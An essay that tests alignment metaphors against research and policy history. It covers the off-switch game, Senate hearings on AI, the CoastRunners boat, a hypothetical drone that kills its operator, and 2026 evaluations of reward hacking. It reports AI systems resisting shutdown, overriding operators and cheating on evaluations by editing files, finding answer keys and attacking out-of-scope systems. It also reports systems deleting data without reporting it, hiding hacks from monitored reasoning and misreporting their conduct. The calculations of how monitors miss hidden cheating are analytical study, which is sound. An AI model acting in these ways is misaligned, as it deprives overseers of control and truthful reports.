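Russell concludes from the myth that a machine shouldn't treat any wish as final, however well it is worded. He proposed three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restated them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. That behaviour includes commands, which the machine treats only as evidence of what somebody wants. Russell told Conn that a robot built this way would have asked Midas whether he really wanted his food, drink and relatives turned to gold, and would have suggested that he point at things and say a magic word instead.

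The formal version is an "assistance game". A person and a robot share one payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts by assigning probabilities to what she might want and revises them based on what she does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game to study when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot has a plan and can carry it out at once without asking her, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while she decides whether to allow it. Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which it is but the robot doesn't.

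- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the good plan and stops the bad one.

The robot does best by waiting, and it has no reason to disable the switch. If she presses it, the robot learns that the plan was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the plan might be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 90% sure of its plan gains by waiting, since it expects a payoff of 9 instead of 7.

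### Where the argument fails

The result depends on the robot being unsure how good its plan is. A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 expects 10 whether it waits or not, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch alone. If there is any chance that the person will stop a good plan by mistake, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

The example can also account for human mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whichever kind of plan it is, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. That value falls to zero when she errs about 43% of the time. A more confident robot would stop waiting at a lower error rate.

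| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a reliable person | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Past its limit, the robot in the top row switches itself off, and the others go ahead without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled error differently, with a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, but they found the same trade-off. Overriding the person is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a badly trained machine can be as confident as a well-trained one, and the calculation uses the machine's confidence whether or not it is justified.

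*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. When the human is fallible, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. A robot that turned itself off at every doubt wouldn't be a solution either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls for an agent that neither blocks nor forces its shutdown, and that works effectively in the meantime.

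The simple game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their example, an assistant has obtained code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 but fails harmlessly on 2.0, for −1. Modern code is worth +5 on 2.0 but crashes 1.0, for −5. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant that serves her best therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she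 is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. Giving the user more information can even make the best assistant ask less often.

Asking also has no downside in these games. If an interruption reduced the user's payoff by just 0.3, the robot that was 99% sure would stop asking. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might not value learning at all, and even if it does, it might not expect to learn what people actually prefer.

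Developers commonly train language models against a reward model, which predicts what people will like. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to the Senate in July 2023, Russell counts this as a special case of an assistance game. But while the system is being optimised against a fixed reward model, nobody is there to correct the score when a top-scoring answer is terrible. That puts the system in the bottom row of the table. Building uncertainty into the score wouldn't be enough, because, as Russell points out, a machine that can't get any further evidence about the objective may as well maximise the average of its guesses. Midas's robot would also need to be able to get answers from Midas.

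### Midas before the Senate

On 25 July 2023, Russell testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. According to the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), he told the senators that the core problem came from systems "pursuing fixed objectives that are mis-specified, the so-called King Midas problem." He didn't tell the story of Midas but moved straight to social media algorithms, which he said had been trained to maximise clicks and had learned to do so by manipulating users and polarising societies.

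Russell stated this just as flatly in his written testimony when he introduced Midas, but he was more cautious in an earlier passage. There he attributed the claim about manipulation to theoretical analysis and simulations, said polarisation would be expected to follow, and complained that researchers couldn't test either at scale because the companies kept their data secret. So the main real-world example of Midas that the senators heard was a plausible hypothesis that Russell stated as fact.

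He also told them that the comparison fitted chatbots badly. Engineers know what a recommendation system is maximising, he said, but large language models learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals that nobody can identify. In his written testimony, he called this "worse" than the Midas problem. He also discussed training on people's ratings there, but only as an imperfect safety measure. He didn't say that the ratings could themselves become a wrongly stated objective, as they do when a chatbot learns to flatter its raters.

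No senator mentioned Midas. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read the written statements, but he picked up other parts of Russell's. He mentioned the physicist Lord Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He also brought up a joke in which aliens email to announce their arrival and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. "We have to be back in the office to answer that email," Blumenthal said. Russell had told that joke in full but used Midas only as a label, in half a sentence, which may be why Blumenthal repeated the joke and not the Midas comparison.

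Blumenthal's opening remarks suggest that the reasoning behind Midas hadn't caught on either. He warned of a device that was "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". According to the off-switch paper, nobody has to program this. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Blumenthal ended the hearing with a different myth, saying he didn't know who the Prometheus of AI was but wanted to see the fire used productively. Fire is dangerous in careless or hostile hands, but the golden touch did harm even though it rightfully belonged to Midas and worked exactly as he had asked.

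### What Russell asked for

Russell supported licensing, outside testing, a national agency and an international body, which the subcommittee had already discussed. He also asked for a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and compulsory recall of systems that break the rules. Offences that would trigger a recall ranged from defaming real people to helping terrorists make biological weapons.

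The senators did take an interest in the last two. Blumenthal asked about the kill switch, using Microsoft's term "safety brakes". Amodei agreed that it made sense and added that regulators would need a way to recall systems when the tests turned out to be wrong. Blumenthal liked recalls but remembered from being a state attorney general that many consumers ignore them, so he wanted enforcement with "teeth" and a "cop on the beat". When Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked each witness for one or two priorities, Russell chose having an agency and removing offending systems from the market.

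Almost none of Russell's proposals depend on the Midas metaphor. The right to know and the ban on killing have nothing to do with badly stated objectives. Russell defended recall by arguing that a company facing ruin would have to learn how its systems work, which applies whatever causes the bad behaviour. His general case for regulation compares AI with aviation, nuclear power, medicines and sandwiches, which he said were subject to far more rules. The kill switch is closer to his research, but in his written testimony he takes it from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy issued in 2018. The off-switch game also shows that even if the law requires a company to install a switch, a machine that is confident about its objective may have a reason to disable it. Russell's wording partly allows for this, since he asks for a mechanism that demonstrably works.

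A rule that followed from the King Midas problem would forbid machines with fixed objectives, or require machines to be uncertain about what people want. Russell asked for neither. He explained in a footnote to his testimony that assistance games are far from developed enough to be a required design, and he had written in 2022 that researchers would have to agree on design templates before policymakers could use them. The only proposal in his testimony that he derives from the King Midas problem is funding for research on several approaches, including assistance games.

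Russell named Midas again in a statement for a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023). The passage is almost the same as in July, but his main request is different. He wanted developers to have to prove to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, or at least that it won't copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame people. Regulators would shut down any system that crosses these "red lines" and remove it from the market. Every copy of an open-source model, which anyone can download, would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator terminate it. This resembles the river in Ovid, a way to take back a gift after it has been given, but Russell drew his comparisons from nuclear power, aviation and medicine. The forum met in private, and his statement doesn't show how the senators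 reacted.

The Midas story was mentioned in the Senate, both in writing and aloud, and supported an argument for research funding, but there is no evidence that it had an effect. Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced their bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that social media platforms have weeks before the July hearing, and Blumenthal listed licensing, testing and a new agency in his opening statement, before Russell spoke. He could have taken some of those ideas from the written testimony, but the other two witnesses were asking for much the same things without using the Midas story.

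### One king and no grader

The story of Midas clearly shows the gap between what people ask for and what they want. He got what he asked for, and the result was terrible. Unlike some genies, Bacchus wasn't playing a trick, and Ovid says he was sorry that Midas hadn't chosen something better. Listeners therefore can't blame a malicious wish-granter and have to look at the objective Midas stated.

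The Midas myth doesn't teach people how training works. Midas makes one wish and gets his full power at once, whereas reward hacking spreads over many rounds of training. The myth also has no flawed grader, because the gold is real. A coding agent that overwrites its tests produces something more like painted lead with a genuine hallmark, and the sensible response is to investigate the office that stamped it. The myth does cover this case, since "pass the tests" was also a wrongly stated objective, but it leads people to rethink what they want when they may only need to stop the agent from editing the test files.

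No one in the story hides anything, either. Midas finds out what is wrong at his next meal, while a developer who watches only the pass rate may see only good results. The myth also has no equivalent for a habit that a model picks up in one task and carries into another, since Midas's touch affects everything around him only because he asked for that.

The Midas story blames the man who made the wish, and he is also the one who goes hungry. Social media companies, by contrast, chose to maximise clicks and made money from it, while any harm fell on users. Hawley came closer to this problem than the myth does when he asked Amodei whether Anthropic told its model not to help massive companies make a profit, and remarked that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. Many people also shape the measure a language model is scored on, including the managers who set targets,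 the engineers who write tests and the contractors who rate answers. If the measure is badly chosen, each of them can blame someone else.

Russell has replies to some of this. Assistance games can include several people, although he lists how a machine should weigh their interests against each other as an open problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he also cites the computer scientist Danny Hillis for the idea that a corporation can itself be a machine with a bad objective, such as a fossil-fuel company that maximises profit at the expense of humanity's future. In the Midas story, such a company is the golden touch, which carries out the wish. This leaves open who gets to ask the company whether it is sure of its objective. Redesigning the software won't settle that question, which concerns regulators and shareholders.

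Some philosophers doubt the tragic ending. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that AI agents won't always do what people want, but finds it "a far step" from there to agents that go on to cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically warned them not to. An agent that cares at all about human preferences would consider how strongly people protest. On this view, Ovid's version is the better guide because Midas cries out and the god listens. But this assumes that somebody notices the problem in time, and a model that has learned to game its grader gives people little reason to protest.

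## The treasure trap, or a prize put in the wrong place

Another common picture of reward hacking is a traveller who stops to collect coins beside the road and never arrives. Unlike Midas, who asked for the wrong thing, the traveller has a good destination, but someone has left a prize in the wrong place. "Treasure trap" is a convenient name for this story, but a web search found no journalist, legislator or researcher who applies the phrase to AI. Krakovna and colleagues, who discuss the best-known example, compare such cases with Midas and with a student copying homework. The picture spreads mainly through two anecdotes, a boat race that OpenAI ran in 2016 and a drone attack that never happened, even in simulation.

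### OpenAI's boat race

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and earn points for hitting targets along the way, but not for progress around the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei say they had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

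The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It steered in a wide circle, timing its movements to hit each target just as the target came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could get by completing the course normally. The score was therefore a hackable proxy in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

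People likely kept telling this story because it really happened, a short video shows all of it, nobody got hurt, and a listener needs no computer science to see what went wrong. It may also have helped that Clark and Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic, which later used the boat as its opening example of specification gaming. Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review was still using it in August 2026 to explain why two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

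Retellings differ on who put the prize there. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a "shaping reward", an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. But the points came with the game. Its makers had laid out the targets for human players, who mostly want to win the race anyway. OpenAI's mistake was to use the same score to train an agent that had no separate goal of winning. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), from a textbook on AI alignment, more accurately describes the researchers as treating the game's built-in score as a proxy for winning.

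Other versions focus on the boat. Meigs, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute think tank, wrote in *Commentary* magazine that the agent "didn't bother with that nicety", meaning the finish line. The AI Incident Database lists the AI as the main cause and gives the timing as "post-deployment", though it happened in an internal experiment.

### Moving the prize

Huckins writes that the solution was to give the agent fewer points for what it collected and more for finishing. Clark and Amodei did not report this change, and it might not have worked as well as it sounds.

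Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run ends when the boat finishes or after 300 seconds. If the boat races, it finishes in 100 seconds and hits 60 targets worth 10 points each. If it circles in the lagoon, it hits three targets every four seconds, earning 7.5 points a second. The designers can add a bonus for crossing the line.

| Strategy | No bonus | Bonus of 100 | Bonus of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
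| Race at once | 600 | 700 | 5,600 |
| Circle for all 300 seconds | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Circle for 200 seconds, then race | 2,100 | 2,200 | 7,100 |

Any bonus above 150 points makes the boat finish the race, but only after 200 seconds in the lagoon. However large the bonus, the boat scores more by collecting points from the targets first, even if each target is worth only one point. Many training algorithms count later points for less than earlier ones, though, so in practice a big enough bonus could make the boat finish early. How big depends on that discount and on how fast the boat scores in the lagoon.

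It would be safer to pay for each target only once, or to pay for progress. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, every position on the course has a value Φ that rises towards the finish, and a move earns

Φ(new position) − Φ(old position).

Going forward earns points and going back loses them. A boat that completes a circle is back where it started, so the lap earns zero points.

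Clark and Amodei made three other proposals. An agent could learn from demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish. People could rate its attempts, and Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer that finishing usually matters, but they saw that this could fail too. It might learn from racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty, and then assume the same in a setting where the stakes are much higher. All three proposals go further than moving the prize, because they replace a score that someone wrote with guidance from people or from other games.

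### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, warned a London conference on combat aircraft against relying too much on AI. He had helped develop a life-saving system for F-16s that pilots had resisted because it took control of the aircraft, and he was now working on robot F-16s that could dogfight. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, summarised his talk near the end of a long report, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. The summary was headed "AI – is Skynet here already?", after the military computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

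Hamilton described a drone that the Air Force was training in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator. It destroyed the communication tower instead, so the operator could no longer call it off.

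A simple example shows the scoring fault. Suppose each missile site is worth 10 points and the operator forbids three strikes out of ten. An obedient drone earns 70 points, and one that first kills the operator earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts the second total to 50, so the drone now scores more by obeying. But destroying the tower still earns 100. The trainers could penalize that too and wait for the drone to find another workaround, or they could award points only for strikes that the operator has explicitly approved. Under that rule, a drone that silences its operator at the start earns nothing.

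That last rule also exposes a weakness in the story. If the drone needed a "yes" before it could fire, it had no reason to kill the only person who could give one. The plot works only if silence counts as permission. Also, a drone that learns by trial and error could learn to destroy the tower only if somebody had put a destructible tower in the simulation and made the refusals stop when it fell.

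### The headlines and the correction

Few news outlets raised such questions at first. The Irish Times (2023) reported that the simulated test had taken place. *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, from the military news site Task & Purpose, had a subheading adapted from *The Terminator*, about a machine that "can't be reasoned with". The War Zone, which covers defence, described the drone as going "full Terminator". The headline of TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* left out the simulation, though the article's first sentence mentioned it. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* used military slang for murdering one's own officer and, like the other headlines, did not mention points.

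On 2 June, the Royal Aeronautical Society added a notice to its report. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the notice, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and wouldn't need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

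In its denial the same day, the Air Force explained the mistake differently. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, suggested that people had probably taken Hamilton's comments out of context, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. This is hard to reconcile with the words the society had printed, "We were training it in simulation", which fit Hamilton's own explanation better.

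The correction spread quickly among journalists. The BBC ran a story about it, titled *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*. The War Zone added it to the original article, and Daily Kos quoted it at length. But on 5 June, PolitiFact was still fact-checking an Instagram video that presented the test as real.

Some writers also treated the correction as a new development in the story. The Daily Beast's *Air Force Now Claims Its Simulated AI Drone DIDN’T Try to Kill* described Hamilton as "backtracking", and the ACLJ (2023), a conservative legal group, wrote that the Air Force was trying to "play cleanup". Anyone who already suspected a cover-up could take the denial as evidence of one. Later that year, Stratton and Kehrt still opened an article for the military news site The War Horse with the drone, its operator's "pesky" decisions and the many Skynet references online.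 Nobody seems to have measured how many people who saw the first headlines also saw the correction.

### Did the drone reach Congress?

There is little evidence that it did. A hearing on battlefield AI on 18 July 2023, less than seven weeks after the correction, was an obvious occasion to mention Hamilton's drone. The House Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Man and Machine* (2024), shows that the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, opened by raising the possibility that machines "might somehow take power". He later said that voters worry about uncontrolled AI and that "everyone has seen Terminator". But neither he nor any of the next seven members to ask questions mentioned the drone.

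Elissa Slotkin asked the witnesses what kept them up at night about military AI. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute said a more efficient enemy with better logistics. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, cited China's investment in drone swarms and radar jamming, then the risk of deploying AI systems without proper guardrails.

Gallagher used *The Terminator* to introduce a question about whether the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI could become a standard for its allies. Wang replied that the principles needed to be backed by a system of testing. He had already called for more testing in his opening statement, where he also said that Scale was building an evaluation platform for language models. His proposal doesn't depend on the film, so the film counts only as a mention.

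Hamilton made the clearest official use of the drone story while withdrawing it. He said that the example, though hypothetical, illustrated real challenges and was why the Air Force was committed to developing AI ethically. He used the story to justify that commitment, but the story can't have caused it, because the Pentagon had already adopted its ethical principles under Mark Esper, who left office in 2020.

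### The same fault as comedy and as mutiny

In both stories, a system gets points for hitting targets but none for what people cared about more, finishing the race or obeying an order not to attack. Yet people laugh at the boat, which circles on fire and has nobody to disobey. The drone story resembles a mutiny because the drone kills a superior who gave it an order. Hamilton encouraged that reading when he said that the system "started realising" that its operator was in the way. It also mattered that he was a senior officer talking about a weapon.

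Each story could easily be told with the other's plot. Someone could say that a boat ordered to race deserted the course and rammed its rivals for treasure, or that a program scored on destroyed targets settled on behaviour that kept the refusals from lowering its score. The first version suggests that the boat needs discipline, and the second leads people to check the scoring.

How frightening or funny a story sounds is a poor guide to the danger. The drone story frightened people although nobody had run the test. The boat's behaviour was real, and Clark and Amodei could call it "harmless and amusing" only because it happened in a video game. They warned in the same passage that imperfect proxies sometimes lead to dangerous actions.

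### Prizes that nobody placed

Of the six questions, the treasure trap best handles the one about the flawed grader. Listeners can see that the points are in the wrong place and that someone could move them. It also shows the goal gap and implies that a person was involved, because somebody must have left the treasure there. The boat race complicates that last point because one group laid out the targets and another decided to train on them.

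The treasure metaphor is less accurate about training pressure. A traveller sees the coins and wants them, whereas training that favoured higher scores was enough to produce the boat's behaviour. The story also leaves out hiding and spread to other behaviour, because the traveller conceals nothing and picks up no bad habits that carry over to other journeys. In Hamilton's story, the drone knows that its operator objects but does not hide its response.

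A bigger problem is that many rewards end up in places where nobody put them. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT developed a fixation on goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that a reward model built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit. Nobody had decided to award points for goblins, so nobody could have found the mistake by reading a list of what earned points.

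Sometimes the prize is in the right place and the fault is in the training environment, so moving the prize would not help. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of a bug in the simulator. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports on work by Pin-Yu Chen's team, which argues that language models can exploit loopholes in their training environment even when the reward is correct.

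*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that newer models also search for weaknesses. Older systems usually found hacks by trying things at random, but recent ones often reason about how people will evaluate them and act on their conclusions. Rogero cites Anthropic's finding in March 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and looked for the answer key online. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times. When the team behind the Chinese model Qwen blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

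Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the research group Palisade, told Huckins that stopping such behaviour is like "playing whack-a-mole", because smarter models get better at hiding it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a later report, from December, that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

In the extreme case, which researchers call reward tampering, a model alters the training process that rewards it. Anthropic compares this to an employee who hacks into the payroll system and adds a zero to their monthly salary. That company needs to secure its payroll system, and changing what it pays people for would not help.

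## The student who cheats on the test

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues explained specification gaming to newcomers by comparing it to a student who copies a classmate's homework, handing in the right answers but learning nothing. They describe the student as exploiting a loophole and never use the word "cheat" in their essay. On their account, a teacher who wants students to learn the material but marks only the answers has set a bad assignment.

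By 2026, "cheating" had become the usual word for this behaviour in headlines, and it also appeared in official reports. The comparison was now to exams instead of homework, and much of the blame had moved from the teacher to the student.

### How "cheating" caught on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, adopted the word "cheating" in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task shouldn't permit. AISI says it applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent".

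Some journalists dropped that condition. CyberScoop, which covers computer security, told readers that the models would "break the rules, cut corners and deceive" their own users, and its caption to AISI's chart said they had all shown some deception. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported for the news site The Next Web that most of the models wouldn't admit to doing anything wrong. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* was closer to the original, since AISI had counted attempts. AISI's staff read the transcripts of the evaluations they publish, and as far as they know, no successful cheat has inflated a published result.

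Google's developers also use the word, in a section of their *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) headed "Assessing specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Government guidance on testing AI now covers cheating in evaluations. In December, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA went further in the title of *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which describes what the agents do as *shakhraistvo*, also the Ukrainian legal term for fraud.

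Researchers who build tests still tend to prefer the technical term. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, for instance, offers agents shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from stray information in files. The name doesn't imply cheating, although a student would get in trouble for doing either in an exam.

### Five models, 475 runs each

In AISI's tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. It has to hack to get the flag, but only within the task's limits. Models that cheated did so without being prompted to, typically by searching the internet for the solution, attacking a system that wasn't the target, or probing the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer.

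According to Constantin, each model did 475 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Together, the five models tried to cheat in about 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. AISI treats such figures as a minimum because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some attempts.

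The headline "Every model cheated" is true, but it would be true of almost any model that wasn't close to perfect, since a model that cheats in only one run in a hundred has a 99% chance of cheating at least once in 475 runs. The cheating rates, which are more informative, showed no clear tendency to rise or fall with a model's ability, and AISI infers that how developers train a model matters a good deal.

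The most dramatic case came from a test that was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat until it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. In an earlier experiment, the research group Palisade also gave models a hopeless task, which was to beat a chess engine far stronger than they were. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the revised figures. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly and hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs.

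Teachers would recognise the pattern, since a desperate student has more reason to cheat. The selection rule gives a similar result without desperation, because the use of loopholes spreads fastest on hard tasks.

### What the models say afterwards

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The models often acknowledged the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. Similarly, a student who says "I thought we could use notes" may be lying or may have misread the instructions, and the examiner can't tell which from the answer alone.

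AISI also examined the reasoning that the models wrote while they worked, and found that the models often didn't mention the cheat in it. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway.

An earlier study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, was more encouraging. It found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice (METR, 2025). The two findings are compatible, because a model may not need to reason before it searches the web for an answer, which would leave a monitor little to read. An elaborate cheat takes planning, and for now that planning tends to appear in the written reasoning.

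Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a METR study in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its result. An Anthropic agent exploited a loophole after its programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. METR's researchers saw no cause for alarm yet. Both agents disobeyed explicit instructions, so neither case fits the genie metaphor, in which failure comes from following instructions too literally.

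### A penalty for mentioning the shortcut

Schools usually punish students they catch cheating, and Google accidentally tested a version of this on a model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report.

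During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Someone who relied on those words to find cheats would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, that share stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the increase.

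The 61% is a fall in vocabulary, not in the number of hacks that the model discussed. At the start, the model mentioned 89 of every 100 hacks and didn't mention 11. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, those 100 became 126 by the end, of which the model mentioned 80 and didn't mention 46. The number it mentioned would then have fallen by only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Even at the end, a careful reader of the reasoning could have found most of the hacks.

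Punishment may work in a school because students weigh the risk. A penalty in training lowers the scores only of attempts that the grader recognises as hacks, so unrecognised hacks keep their full marks. If nine in ten of the hacks in the earlier worked example were openly discussed, and a penalty eliminated all of those at the start, it would delay the takeover by only two rounds and leave a model that cheats without mentioning it.

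A penalty for shortcuts can still help if it depends on what the model did, such as changing a test file, and if the check is hard to evade. Google concluded only that developers shouldn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Teachers who want pupils to admit mistakes face a similar choice.

### When the catches stop

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of models that includes a test for reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. A model fails if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary. One agent, which was asked to free up storage that several teams shared, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and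 finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, gaming 0.8% of scenarios, and OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. InternetUA reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The highest rates were 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The line under the headline of Cawley's article was "The end of reward hacking?", but the figures compare companies and can't show how far any one company's models have improved. The 0.8% also isn't directly comparable with AISI's 12.6% for an OpenAI model in July, because the two organisations used different tasks and counted different things.

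Even a real fall in detected cheating would need interpreting. In May 2026, Chris Painter, METR's president, asked what teachers should conclude if they used to catch a student cheating often and now never do. The student may have become honest or may have become better at hiding the cheating.

The answer depends on how good the teachers are at catching cheats. Suppose they start with even odds between honesty and hidden cheating, and then ten tests go by without a catch. An honest student always produces that record. If each test has a 20% chance of catching a hidden cheat, such a student gets through all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. Because the starting odds were even, the chance of hidden cheating is now

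0.107 / (1 + 0.107) ≈ 0.097,

or about 10%. If each test catches a cheat only 2% of the time, the chance is still about 45%, and the ten clean tests have taught the teachers almost nothing.

| Chance that one test catches a hidden cheat | Chance that a hidden cheat passes ten tests | Chance of hidden cheating after ten clean tests | Clean tests needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5 |
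| 20% | 10.7% | 9.7% | 14 |
| 10% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 28 |
| 2% | 81.7% | 45.0% | 146 |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | no number is enough |

The first column combines how often the model cheats with how often the monitor catches it. If a model cheats in 10% of runs and the monitor catches one cheat in five, each run has a 2% chance of exposing it. Ten runs are far too few in that case, but 475 clean runs would bring the chance of hidden cheating below 0.01%.

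That calculation assumes that each run is an independent chance to catch the model. If a model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, the bottom row applies, and more tests of the same kind don't help.

In practice, nobody knows which row applies. Suppose the teachers think that a hidden cheat is equally likely to be clumsy, with a 20% chance of exposure per test, or skilled, with a 2% chance. After ten clean tests, they should lower their estimate of the chance of hidden cheating to about 32%. If there is any, there is now an 88% chance that it is the skilled kind, which is harder to detect.

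Testers can estimate the catch rate by giving a monitor known cheats and counting how many it spots. AISI did this with examples that its staff had identified by hand. The weakness of this method is that it tests only cheats that people were able to find. Models may also have abilities that nobody has measured. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what appears in its reasoning than any current model, and that the test that revealed this didn't exist when the model came out. This ability makes reasoning that shows no sign of cheating less reassuring, though it doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything.

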